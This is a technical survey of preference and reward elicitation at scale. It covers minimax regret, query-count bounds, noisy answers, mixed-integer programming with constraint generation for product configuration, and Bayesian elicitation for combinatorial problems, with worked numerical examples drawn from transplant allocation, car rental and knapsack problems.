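# How preference and reward elicitation scales to large decision problems

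## What elicitation is and what grows with the problem

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they want, well enough to make a choice on their behalf. It has long been part of decision analysis and market research, and computer scientists use it in software that recommends decisions to many people. The options and their effects are often the same for every user, but tastes differ widely, as Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues observe in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006). For example, a car-rental company can enter its fleet into the system once, but it has to learn each customer's preferences separately.

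*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a small modern example from medicine, in which 26 people judged how a heart-transplant system should trade off six goals, including life years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and the distance each heart travels. Participants compared two hypothetical results of an allocation policy and either picked one or answered that the two were too close to call. Estimating a participant's weights on the six goals took 39.8 questions on average. The averaged weights then became the objective in a computer search for a better allocation policy.

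A decision problem with six weights is small. But a product with thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion possible versions, and a system that acts over many time steps has more possible plans than anyone could list. Four kinds of work can grow with the problem: asking the questions, computing between questions, finding the best decision at the end, and showing that the decision is good.

### The loop

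Nearly all methods follow the same loop. The program keeps a record of the preferences the person might have, finds a decision that looks good given that record, and checks whether the decision is good enough. If it isn't, the program chooses a question, asks it, updates the record with the answer, and repeats the process.

A utility function represents the person's preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Some methods keep the feasible set, which contains all utility functions that agree with the person's answers so far. Others keep a posterior, which is a probability distribution over utility functions given those answers.

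The most common choice by far is a linear utility function. Describe an outcome by $d$ numbers, give each number a weight, and add up:

$$u(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any choice, so we can scale them to sum to 1, which leaves $d-1$ free numbers. A slightly looser form is additive utility, $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, where each feature contributes its own amount regardless of the others. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preferences and Utility*, notes that additivity greatly simplifies elicitation. But an additive function can't represent a preference for a roof rack only on a large car.

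A Markov decision process (MDP) models decisions made in sequence. It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. The reward function serves as the utility function, giving a number to each state or to each action taken in a state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the usual objective is to maximise the expected total reward (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, 2026). If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, a policy's value is $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ holds the expected total of each feature under that policy. A policy can then be treated as an option $x$ with a score on each feature, so everything below about linear utility also applies to policies.

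The questions, or queries, come in a few types. In a bound query the person says whether some utility lies above a stated number. People find such numbers hard to judge, so decision analysts instead ask whether the person would take this car for certain or a gamble that gives the best car with probability $q$ and the worst car otherwise. Taking the car puts its utility above $q$, on a scale where the worst car is 0 and the best is 1. In a pairwise comparison the person picks one of two options. Picking $x$ over $y$ implies $w \cdot (x-y) \ge 0$, which rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. A choice from a set of $k$ options gives $k-1$ such inequalities at once, but the person must read $k$ descriptions. In a direct value query the person states the utility itself, which is the most informative answer and the hardest to give.

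### Regret

"Good enough" needs a definition that works while the utility function is still uncertain. The one that recurs most often is regret: the value lost by taking one decision instead of the best one, under a given utility function. The max regret of a decision is the largest regret it could have under any function in the feasible set $U$, and minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any available decision achieves:

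$$MMR(U) = \min_{x} \; \max_{u \in U} \; \max_{x'} \; \big[u(x') - u(x)\big]$$

Suppose three options have scores $(x_1, x_2)$ on two features: $A = (10, 0)$, $B = (0, 10)$ and $C = (6, 6)$. An option's utility is $w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$, and the program's only information about $w$ is that it lies between 0 and 1.

| Option | Utility | at w = 0 | at w = 0.5 | at w = 1 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
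| A | 10w | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10(1 − w) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Someone who chooses $A$ and turns out to care only about the second feature loses 10. With $C$ the loss is at most 4, so $C$ is the minimax choice before any questions are asked.

The program then asks for two comparisons. The person prefers $C$ to $A$, so $6 \ge 10w$ and $w$ is at most 0.6. The person also prefers $C$ to $B$, so $w$ is at least 0.4. No option beats $C$ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, so max regret is now zero. This proves that $C$ is the best choice, even though the remaining interval for $w$ covers a fifth of the scale. If the person had preferred $A$ in the first comparison, one question would have been enough, because $A$ beats both rivals whenever $w$ exceeds 0.6. Narrowing $w$ to an interval of width 0.01 would have taken about seven questions, nearly all of them unnecessary for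 choosing the best option.

A good decision requires less information than a full utility function contains, often far less. Boutilier and colleagues base their approach on this. Preferences about products that nobody can build don't affect the decision, nor do fine distinctions among products already ruled out.

This saving in questions depends on a fixed set of options. Adding $D = (9, 3)$ to the example makes the best choice uncertain again, because $D$ beats $C$ when $w$ is above 0.5. Transplant policy has the same problem because the achievable outcomes shift with donor supply and clinical practice. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore asked more questions to get accurate weights, which they could apply to policies that did not yet exist.

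Minimax regret can also violate the principle that an irrelevant extra option should not change the choice between the others, and many regard it as too cautious. If every value of $w$ in the example is equally likely, the expected regret of $C$ is only 1.6, compared with a worst case of 4. Boutilier and colleagues answer that sensible probabilities over people's utility functions are hard to obtain, and that a good average is little consolation to a user whose own recommendation turned out badly. They report that procurement clients wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they might miss. This defence seems fair where bounds are easy to get and answers are reliable.

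### Counting questions

A yes-or-no answer splits the remaining possibilities into at most two groups, so $k$ answers can separate at most $2^k$ cases. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 utility functions. If the unknown is a single number between 0 and 1, asking whether it lies above the midpoint of the remaining interval halves that interval, so about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions narrow it to width $\varepsilon$. A width of 0.01 takes seven questions, and a width of 0.001 takes ten.

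With $d$ unknown numbers there are roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ cases to tell apart, which takes about $d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. This count grows linearly with the number of unknowns but only logarithmically with precision. Finding six numbers to within 0.01 takes 42 questions, and another decimal place brings the total to 60. Finding a thousand numbers to within 0.01 takes 7,000, which is more than anybody will answer.

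Choosing better questions doesn't avoid this. For linear utilities, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that any method based on comparisons needs at least on the order of $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ of them in the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues give an upper bound for a strategy that always asks about the midpoint of the widest remaining interval. With $n$ unknown parameters, every $n$ questions cut the widest interval by at least half, and minimax regret falls below $\varepsilon$ after $n \log(R/\varepsilon)$ questions, where $R$ is an upper bound on the initial regret. Choo and colleagues get a similar bound for a person who only accepts or rejects lotteries over $m$ options according to a private minimum standard. Their procedure asks about each option alone, then mixes a rejected option with an accepted one and uses binary search to find the mixture at which the person's answer changes.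 At most $m-1$ such mixtures determine the whole acceptance rule, so the total is on the order of $m \log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions.

The number of unknowns depends on how much structure one assumes. If each version of the thirty-feature product has its own utility, there are a billion numbers to learn. If utility is additive across features, there are thirty, and letting every pair of features interact adds 435 more. An MDP with 1,000 states and ten actions has 10,000 unknown rewards if each action in each state has its own, and it has $10^{1000}$ policies that pick one fixed action per state. If any of these policies could be the unique best, identifying the best one takes at least 3,322 yes-or-no answers in the worst case.

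Zilberstein and colleagues consider two people whose utilities have no structure beyond the rule that more of each feature is never worse. Finding the outcome with the highest total utility for the pair can require communication exponential in the number of features, so they use linear utilities instead. A similar problem arises in auctions for packages of goods.

People have little patience for answering questions. In the transplant study, those who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average. Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the number needed. In simulations with six weights, random comparisons failed to reach the target accuracy within 250 queries, while a method that chose each comparison to cut through the centre of the set of weights still consistent with earlier answers needed up to about 50.

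### Noisy answers

All these counts make the still-common assumption that people answer correctly. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) states as a premise that there is one true utility function and no error in the answers or in recording them.

People do make mistakes, mostly between options that they value almost equally. The standard description is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the difference in utility:

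$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly choices depend on utility. With $\beta = 1$, two options of equal utility are each chosen half the time. If their utilities differ by 1, the better option is chosen 73% of the time, and if they differ by 4, 98% of the time. With more than two options, the probability of choosing option $x$ is proportional to $e^{\beta u(x)}$.

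One wrong answer can make a method that treats every answer as correct choose the wrong option. Suppose the true $w$ in the example is 0.65, so that $A$ is worth 6.5 and $C$ is worth 6. Under the model, the person will still pick $C$ over $A$ about 38% of the time. The program then limits the feasible set to $w$ of at most 0.6, which excludes the true value, and after one more answer it returns $C$ as certainly the best option, although $A$ is better. A posterior avoids this by multiplying the probability of each candidate $w$ by the probability that someone with that $w$ would have given the observed answer. An unlikely answer then lowers a candidate's probability without ruling it out. However, an answer that is wrong 27% of the time carries at most about 0.16 of a bit of information, so the program needs to ask at least six times as many questions.

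A simpler repair, used by Zilberstein and colleagues, is to loosen each inequality by a margin and read "x over y" as $w \cdot (x-y) \ge -\delta$. Their simulations show that robustness to noisy answers matters as well as the number of questions. A rival method with a near-optimal query count needed about as few questions as theirs when answers were perfect, but their method had 30% less error when answers were noisy.

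### The optimisation problems underneath

Between questions, the program has to solve optimisation problems, and most of those in this report belong to two families. A linear program (LP) maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under linear utility, finding the worst-case regret of option $x$ against option $x'$ is an LP that maximises $w \cdot (x' - x)$ over all weights $w$ that satisfy the answers so far. For $C$ against $A$ at the start, the LP maximises $10w - 6$ for $w$ between 0 and 1, which gives 4. The transplant study used LPs of this kind to screen millions of six-dimensional candidates in seconds.

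With a billion options, there are too many pairs to write an LP for each, so the program must search over the options as well. A mixed-integer program (MIP) does this by requiring some variables to be whole numbers. Each yes-or-no feature becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, and a rule such as "the product must have feature A or feature B" becomes the inequality $A + B \ge 1$. When there are too many inequalities to write down, constraint generation starts with a few and repeatedly adds the most violated one until none is violated.

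MIPs are NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. People read too much into this result, which concerns only the worst instances. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, concludes only that one can't expect to solve all instances quickly. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that MIP codes of 2019 ran 3.5 million times faster than those of 1990, not counting gains from faster hardware.

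A relaxation is an easier problem made by dropping constraints, usually the whole-number requirement, which turns a MIP into an LP. Suppose a product can have three features, each worth 1, but no two of them are compatible. The best product has one feature and is worth 1. The relaxed problem allows half of each feature, for a total of 1.5. Half a feature can't be built, and rounding the halves up breaks the compatibility rule, but 1.5 is still an upper bound on the value of any real product. Since values here are whole numbers, no product can be worth more than 1.

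### Four costs

More queries mean more work for the person answering, and more computation per query means a longer wait between questions. A designer can often trade one for the other. Asking about the parameter with the widest interval requires no optimisation. Boutilier and colleagues tested a much more demanding strategy, which solves the minimax regret problem for both possible answers to a question about each parameter, then asks the question with the largest average improvement. With $n$ parameters, this means solving $2n$ hard problems before each question, which they found infeasible for large cases. Structure in the utility function can reduce the computation. When utility is a sum of terms over small groups of features, the work of finding the best comparison grows linearly with the number of groups and quadratically with the number of outcomes in each, according to *Minimax regret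 based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012). The choice of criterion also affects the computation. The experiments in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) used smaller problems for regret than for worst-case utility, because the regret problem is harder to solve.

Even after all the questions have been answered, the final optimisation can be hard. Choo and colleagues study a problem in which many people each accept or reject lotteries, and the aim is to please as many of them as possible. This is NP-hard even when everybody's utilities and standards are known exactly, so more questions would not make it easy. In the transplant study, the researchers used integer programming to compute ideal allocations for past months, then trained a neural network to imitate them without knowledge of the future. On later data from 2019, the network's policy achieved 95% of the utility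 possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing US policy.

Verification means showing that what was learned is good enough. Minimax regret provides a direct test, since a program can stop once regret falls below a tolerance. At a tolerance of zero, it returns a provably optimal choice, as *RIGA* (2023) sets out for linear utilities. Other methods offer less. For example, the cutting method in the transplant study has no advance limit on the number of questions and only measures afterward how wide the remaining set of weights is.

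Both kinds of certificate depend on the person's preferences having the assumed form, and testing that requires new answers. Zilberstein and colleagues gave each participant ten more random comparisons, and the learned linear functions matched 75.8% of the answers. The figure rose to 93.6% after they excluded the "too close to call" answers and allowed disagreements within a margin of 0.1, so most of the misses were near-ties. They also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, to see whether a more flexible model than a weighted sum would predict better. For the 13 participants who had written explanations, the best language model reached 79.2%, against 82.3% for the linear functions.

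## Configuring a product with exact worst-case regret

A program can stop asking questions once minimax regret is low enough, but checking this requires comparing every available product with every other. Twenty yes-or-no attributes already give 1,048,576 configurations and about a trillion ordered pairs, too many to list. The program must also respect hard constraints, such as a rule that no luxury sedan has a four-cylinder engine. Boutilier and colleagues nevertheless computed exact minimax regret for a car-rental problem with 62 billion configurations in 15 seconds on a PC of the time. Their method relies on structure in the utility function and on the fact that only a few rival products usually matter.

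### Utility as a sum over small groups

Generalised additive utility can represent preferences that a plain sum over attributes can't, such as wanting a pool only if there is a fence. It is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap:

$$u(x) = \sum_k f_k(x[k])$$

Here $x[k]$ is the part of configuration $x$ that concerns group $k$. Each value a term can take is one utility parameter. Twenty groups of three yes-or-no attributes have 20 × 8 = 160 parameters. Without this structure, there would be a million separate utilities. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound on each parameter.

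A small example, simplified from one in Boutilier and colleagues, has three optional features. Every product must have A or B (or both), and must also have B or C (or both). Five products satisfy these rules: ABC, AB, AC, BC and B, where the letters name the features that are present. Utility is the sum of a term for A and B and a term for B and C, with these bounds:

| Group | Both present | Only the first | Only the second |
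|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 to 17 | 5 to 8 | 10 to 11 |
| B and C | 2 to 4 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 8 |

The program first works out how much a person could lose by getting one product instead of another. Where the two products agree on a group, that group contributes nothing, because the same unknown number appears on both sides. Where they differ, the worst case puts the rival's parameter at its upper bound and the chosen product's parameter at its lower bound. ABC and AB agree on the first group and differ on the second, so choosing ABC instead of AB could cost 10 − 2 = 8. The full table is:

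| Chosen | vs ABC | vs AB | vs AC | vs BC | vs B | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| AB | 4 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| AC | 12 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| BC | 7 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| B | 11 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

AB is the best choice, with a minimax regret of 7. For 62 billion products, the program can't fill in even one row of such a table, so it has to search for the row's largest entry.

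### Finding the worst rival

For a given product $x$, a MIP finds the rival that gives the largest regret. It has a 0-1 variable for each feature of the rival and another 0-1 variable, $I$, for each utility parameter, which equals 1 when the rival uses that parameter. Inequalities tie the two kinds together. The variable for "A without B", for instance, can't exceed $A$ or $1 - B$. The hard constraints become $A + B \ge 1$ and $B + C \ge 1$. The objective adds up the regret from each group:

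$$MR(x) = \max \sum_k \sum_{x'[k]} r_{x[k],\,x'[k]} \; I_{x'[k]}$$

The numbers $r$ are the group regrets from the previous step, so they are fixed before the search starts. Apart from the hard constraints, the size of this MIP grows with the number of parameters, so the car-rental problem needs hundreds of these variables rather than billions.

Separate bounds on each parameter make this possible, because they let the program work out the worst utilities in advance. But if the person has compared two complete products, the answer is an inequality that involves many parameters at once, and the worst value of one parameter then depends on the others. The solver has to choose the rival and the utilities together. Its objective now contains products $U \cdot I$ of an unknown utility and a 0-1 variable, which a linear program can't handle. Boutilier and colleagues replace each product with a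 new variable $Y$ and two inequalities:

$$Y \le \bar{u}\, I, \qquad Y \le U$$

$\bar{u}$ is any number that $U$ can't exceed. Suppose $\bar{u} = 17$ and $U = 12$. If $I = 1$, the inequalities allow $Y$ up to 12, and the solver sets it to 12 because it is maximising. If $I = 0$, $Y$ can't exceed 0. Either way $Y$ equals the product $UI$, and the problem is linear again. This version requires nonnegative utilities, but a lower limit on $U$ extends it to negative ones.

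The value of $\bar{u}$ doesn't affect the answer but can affect the running time. MIP solvers get their bounds from a relaxation in which $I$ may be a fraction. With $\bar{u} = 17$, $I$ must be at least 0.71 for the relaxation to count the full utility of 12. With $\bar{u} = 1{,}000$, $I$ only has to be 0.012, so the relaxation can count nearly every parameter at once and gives a much weaker bound.

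### Adding one rival at a time

The program still has to choose the product with the smallest max regret. Written as a single MIP, this means minimising a number $M$ that is at least as large as the regret against each feasible rival, which takes one inequality per configuration. Constraint generation starts with one arbitrary rival on a list and repeats three steps:

1. Find the product with the smallest worst-case regret against the rivals on the list. Call that regret $m$.
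2. Use the MIP above to find this product's true max regret $r$ and the rival that causes it.
3. If $r$ is larger than $m$, add that rival to the list and go back to step 1. If they are equal, stop.

In the example, starting with ABC as the only rival, the loop takes three rounds:

| Round | Rivals on the list | Product chosen | m | r | Rival added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | ABC | 0 | 10 | B |
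| 2 | ABC, B | AB | 4 | 7 | AC |
| 3 | ABC, B, AC | AB | 7 | 7 | none |

Leaving rivals off the list can only lower the computed regret, so $m$ is never above the true minimax regret. The true minimax regret is also never above $r$, because $r$ is the max regret of a feasible product. The answer is therefore exact when $m = r$. The loop must eventually reach this point, because whenever $r$ is above $m$, the rival that produces $r$ is not yet on the list. Each unfinished round therefore adds a new configuration, and there are finitely many. When the answers include comparisons, each list entry pairs a rival with a utility function, but the loop is otherwise the same.

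The program still gives a guarantee if it stops early. After the second round of the example, minimax regret lies between 4 and 7, and a person who takes AB loses at most 7. AB is already the right choice at that point, but the program needs the third round to prove it.

Constraint generation could in principle take as many rounds as there are configurations. Boutilier and colleagues describe an alternative that eliminates the attributes one by one and encodes all the inequalities in a compact set, whose size is exponential only in a measure of how densely the groups and hard constraints overlap. They found constraint generation usually much faster and easier to program, and used it in all their experiments despite its weaker worst-case guarantee.

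Few rivals turned out to be necessary in both of their realistic problems:

| Problem | Attributes | Configurations | Utility parameters | Rivals generated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 20 | 47,775,744 | 160 | 7 | 0.48 s |
| Car rental | 26 | 61,917,360,000 | 435 | 63 | 15 s |

On random problems with 30 attributes, the loop needed an average of 47 rivals out of 2.8 × 10¹⁶ possible. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of attributes, but it fell exponentially as the bounds tightened, so the computation gets easier as the person answers more questions. The program can save more time by starting each computation with the previous list of rivals, since a single answer rarely changes much. Most of the progress comes early. In one car-rental run, the first ten rivals took 1.7 seconds and all 57 took 24.6 seconds.

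### Which question to ask

Under the "halve the largest gap" rule, which gives the worst-case bound on questions in the previous section, the program asks about the midpoint of the widest interval. In the example, that interval is for B without C, which is worth between 0 and 10, so the program asks whether it is worth more than 5. A yes cuts minimax regret from 7 to 2, while a no cuts it to 5 and changes the recommendation to ABC.

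The other main rule, current solution, picks the parameter with the widest interval among those that belong to the recommended product or its worst rival. In this example it leads to the same question. Now suppose that having neither B nor C could be worth anything from 0 to 50. The "halve the largest gap" rule would select that combination first, even though the constraints exclude every product that has it, but current solution would never select it. However, current solution has no comparable worst-case guarantee, because some answers leave the regret between the two products unchanged.

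Boutilier and colleagues tested both rules on simulated respondents, averaging over 45 runs per problem. The car-rental model had 150 parameters, and minimax regret started at about 18% of the best product's utility. The current-solution rule reduced regret to below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero within 160. In the real-estate problem, the same rule reduced regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. The halve-the-largest-gap rule did much worse on the car-rental problem, where it needs 150 questions just to halve every interval once.

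Computing exact regret before each question took 83 seconds on average for the cars, which is too slow for a conversation. Capping the computation at five seconds barely affected the quality of the questions. An even faster strategy is to take the product with the highest possible utility and the product with the highest guaranteed utility, and ask about the widest interval in either. Finding these two products takes only ordinary optimisation, about 0.1 seconds per question, and the questions worked nearly as well as those from the current-solution strategy. On problems with ten attributes, both strategies came close to the far slower one of trying out every possible question before choosing one.

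The number of questions, rather than computation, was therefore the main remaining obstacle at this size. Boutilier and colleagues consider 160 questions reasonable for high-stakes configuration but concede that this may be too many for ordinary consumers.

The same idea extends to comparisons, where the program can ask the person to choose between the recommended product and its worst rival. If the person picks the recommended one, the regret between the two drops to zero. Boutilier and colleagues expected this to work well but did not test it. Viappiani and Boutilier later supported the idea further by proving that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about.

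### Putting local answers on one scale

When groups overlap, a number for what "B without C" is worth may not mean anything, although the example so far has assumed that a person can give one. Suppose A with B scores 10 in the first group and A without B scores 5. If we subtract 6 from the first group's score and add 6 to the second's whenever B is present, every product keeps the same total utility. But in the first group, A with B now scores 4 and A without B still scores 5, so their order has reversed. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes this as utility that can "flow" between groups through the attributes they share.

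Their solution is to fix the neighbouring attributes. To ask about A and B, the program sets C to a reference level, say absent, because C shares a group with B. It then asks whether the person prefers a given combination of A and B or a gamble between the best and worst combinations, all else being equal. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that the answer doesn't depend on the levels of the remaining attributes, so the question needn't mention them. This matters because people struggle to compare options that differ on more than five or six attributes.

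Such questions place each combination on a scale from 0 to 1 within its own group, but they don't establish how groups compare. If a car's engine and size score 0.8 and its safety features also score 0.8, either group could still matter more to the customer. The program therefore also asks about complete outcomes, called anchors. In each anchor, one group takes its best or worst combination while all other attributes stay at their reference levels, and the person compares this outcome with a gamble between the best and worst cars overall. With $m$ groups there are $2m$ anchors, so 13 groups need 26.

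The utility of any product then follows from these answers, after a correction for overlap. In the three-feature example, if the reference level of every feature is "absent", the product with all three features has utility

$$u(ABC) = u(AB) + u(BC) - u(B)$$

The last term subtracts B's contribution once, because the first two terms both count it. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the anchors are unnecessary if every term is already in the same unit, such as the amount a customer would pay for a combination of features.

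Anchors complicate the MIP because each term of the utility function is now an unknown scale multiplied by unknown local values. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* avoids this problem by requiring that each answer about local values concern only one group. Because the scales are always positive, the program can then find the worst local values separately for each group with a small LP, or with simple arithmetic if it has only bounds. This leaves each group's scale multiplied by a 0-1 variable. The program makes these terms linear much as before, replacing them with variables $Y$ that must be zero for combinations the rival doesn't use and must add up to the group's scale. However, it can't easily use ordinary comparisons between two complete products, because they link the groups and make the objective quadratic again.

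The paper tested this on a car-rental model with 13 groups and 378 parameters, using 20 simulated respondents. Updating the recommendation took about a second after each answer. All the strategies except one that used only local comparisons reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even without questions about complete cars. But only the strategies with anchor questions reduced regret to zero, because local answers never narrow the bounds on the scales. Local comparisons, which are easier to answer than gambles, worked well for about the first ten questions. So a program can begin with easy questions about a few attributes and save questions about complete cars for customers who want a very strict guarantee.

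A second test used a database of 186 apartments, which the program can compare directly without a MIP. *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) tested the method with 40 people who searched for student housing.

### When the person makes a mistake

The simulated respondents in these tests never answer wrongly. When a real person does, the program can't detect the error, because both rules for bound questions always ask about a point inside the current interval, where either answer is consistent with all the person's earlier answers. The computation therefore continues despite the error.

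A small mistake in an answer can raise the real regret only slightly above what the program reports. Suppose B without C is worth 5.5 but the person says it is worth less than 5. The true value is 0.5 outside the recorded interval, so the real regret of any product is at most 0.5 more than the program reports. Mistakes on several parameters add up, though, and a person who misreads a question may put the true value far outside the interval.

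Some errors are also systematic. Gamble questions assume that people follow expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability, but *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* points to strong evidence from psychology that people deviate from the theory in consistent ways. Asking the same question again would then repeat the error.

The regret approach can be adapted to handle unsure or mistaken answers. A person who finds two options nearly equal can answer "I don't know", which Boutilier and colleagues would turn into a constraint that the two utilities are close. The program can also loosen every answer by a margin, as the transplant study did. With a margin of 0.5, "more than 5" becomes "more than 4.5", and the regret bound stays valid as long as no mistake is larger than 0.5. But repeated halving then can't make an interval narrower than 1, so regret may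 never reach zero. A margin seems worthwhile when mistakes are small, but not when a few answers are badly wrong, because it would have to cover the largest mistake.

Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, argue that minimax regret methods can't handle inaccurate or contradictory answers, so their program doesn't keep a feasible set of weights. It learns weights on logical conditions, such as a total travel time under five hours, from comparisons between pairs of options. A comparison that conflicts with the weights adds a penalty but doesn't rule them out. The program also accepts continuous attributes such as distance and time. It finds the exact best option under the learned weights, but it can't bound how far that option might be from the person's true favourite. A posterior also tolerates mistakes, but Boutilier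 and colleagues note that it usually can't bound the worst-case loss either.

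## Combinatorial choices when answers are noisy

A program that keeps a posterior over utility functions can recover from a wrong answer, but it must average over many possible functions while it searches the options. This is hard when the options are combinations. In the knapsack problem, for example, one chooses items whose total weight stays below a limit. If each item has a value on several criteria, the best selection depends on how much the person cares about each criterion. Assigning people to resources and planning delivery routes raise the same difficulty. Most methods assume that utility is linear in the criteria and learn the weights by asking the person to compare complete solutions.

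*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* credits Bertsimas and O'Hair with one way to handle wrong answers, which keeps the inequalities but lets the solver reverse a limited number of past answers. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, instead keep a posterior over the weights. Their earlier method, which they tested on 100 alternatives, compared every pair. The new one handles knapsack problems with about $2^{99}$ feasible selections.

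### Regret averaged over sampled weights

The program draws a sample $S$ of weight vectors from the posterior. Write $f_w(x)$ for the utility of solution $x$ under weights $w$. The pairwise expected regret of choosing $x$ instead of $y$ is the average loss over the sample, where weights that favour $x$ count as zero:

$$PER(x, y) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{w \in S} \max\{0,\; f_w(y) - f_w(x)\}$$

The max expected regret of $x$ is its pairwise expected regret against the worst rival. Minimax expected regret is the smallest max expected regret that any solution achieves:

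$$MMER = \min_x \max_y PER(x, y)$$

Take again the options $A = (10, 0)$, $B = (0, 10)$ and $C = (6, 6)$, with weight $w$ on the first score and $1-w$ on the second. Suppose the sample contains five values of $w$:

| w | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Probability before any answer | Probability after "C over A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 20% | 31% |
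| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 20% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 20% | 2% |

Before any answer, choosing $C$ instead of $A$ loses 1 if $w$ is 0.7 and 3 if $w$ is 0.9, so the pairwise expected regret of $C$ against $A$ is 0.8. It is also 0.8 against $B$. $A$ and $B$ each have a max expected regret of 2.4, so the program recommends $C$.

In the last column, the person judges the difference in utility with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. A strict inequality would have ruled out 0.7 and 0.9, but here they only become less likely. The recommendation changes to $B$, whose max expected regret is now 0.65. $B$'s expected regret is largest against $C$, so the program next asks the person to compare the two.

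Max expected regret can understate the expected loss because it compares the chosen option with only one rival at a time. Before any answers are received, the average loss from choosing $C$ instead of the best option for each $w$ is 1.6, twice the figure above.

With continuous weights, no simple formula gives the posterior after a yes-or-no answer. Bourdache and colleagues start with a broad Gaussian distribution and treat each answer as the sign of a hidden number, the difference in utility plus noise. With this number, updating the distribution would be routine. Their program therefore draws weights from the current distribution, uses them to draw hidden numbers whose sign matches the answer, updates the distribution for each number and averages the results. It repeats these steps to approximate the posterior.

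### How large the program becomes

Finding the worst rival of a given solution requires solving a MIP. Maximising a sum of $\max\{0, \cdot\}$ terms is not a linear problem, so each sampled weight vector gets a 0-1 variable that equals 1 when the rival is better under those weights. A second variable replaces the product of this variable and the rival's utility, much as in exact regret for product configuration. The MIP has two extra variables per sampled weight vector, however many solutions exist.

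The program again finds the best recommendation by constraint generation, adding one rival at a time to a list. Each rival adds one 0-1 variable and one continuous variable for every sampled weight vector. With $|S|$ weight vectors and $|A|$ rivals, the MIP therefore has $|S||A|$ extra variables of each type and $|A| + 6|S||A|$ inequalities on top of the problem's own constraints.

Bourdache and colleagues draw 100 weight vectors before each question, group them into 20 clusters, and use only the cluster centres, each weighted by the share of vectors in its cluster. The initial list contains the best solution for each centre. With 20 centres and 20 rivals, there are 400 extra 0-1 variables and 2,420 inequalities. Using all 100 vectors, with a different best solution for each, would require 10,000 variables and 60,100 inequalities. Using more than 20 clusters took longer and did not improve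 the recommendations much.

Some of these 0-1 variables seem avoidable. The program needs them when it searches for a rival, because it is then maximising. When it searches for the recommendation, it is minimising, so a continuous variable constrained to be at least 0 and at least the loss would take the correct value without them.

Bourdache and colleagues tested the method on 50 random instances of each of two problems, with at most 15 questions per simulated respondent. The knapsack problem had 100 items and five criteria, and the program took about 4 seconds between questions. The other problem was to assign 50 agents to five resources, also with five criteria, and the program took one to two seconds between questions. In the knapsack problem, the final recommendation averaged at least 98% of the best possible utility when 16% of answers were wrong, and at least 96% when 24% were wrong.

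At the higher error rate, a minimax regret method that treats every answer as correct stopped after fewer questions, but its recommendation never exceeded 94% of the best utility and reached at most 90% in three quarters of the instances. With the posterior, the recommendation achieved at least 95% of the best utility in three quarters of the instances from the sixth question on.

These tests favour the posterior somewhat, because the simulated errors followed the same noise model the program used for its updates. Real people may make other kinds of errors. The method also has no worst-case guarantee. Constraint generation finds the exact minimax expected regret for the 20 cluster centres, but the centres only approximate the posterior, and an unlikely set of weights can still produce a large loss.

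### Searching the weights instead of the solutions

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and mutates them to create new ones, and selects the best for the next round. In *RIGA*, each candidate is a vector of preference weights paired with a solution that is best, or nearly best, under those weights. The initial vectors are the corners of the feasible set. Each new vector is a random mixture of two existing ones, with some random changes.

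An ordinary solver then finds a good solution for each new weight vector. The program asks the person to compare solutions in the population until minimax regret within the population falls below a tolerance. It keeps the best solution and those with the most similar scores, then starts the next round. In a knapsack test with five criteria, the average gap to the optimum was 0.09% when the algorithm combined and mutated weights, compared with 5.4% when it combined and mutated the solutions directly.

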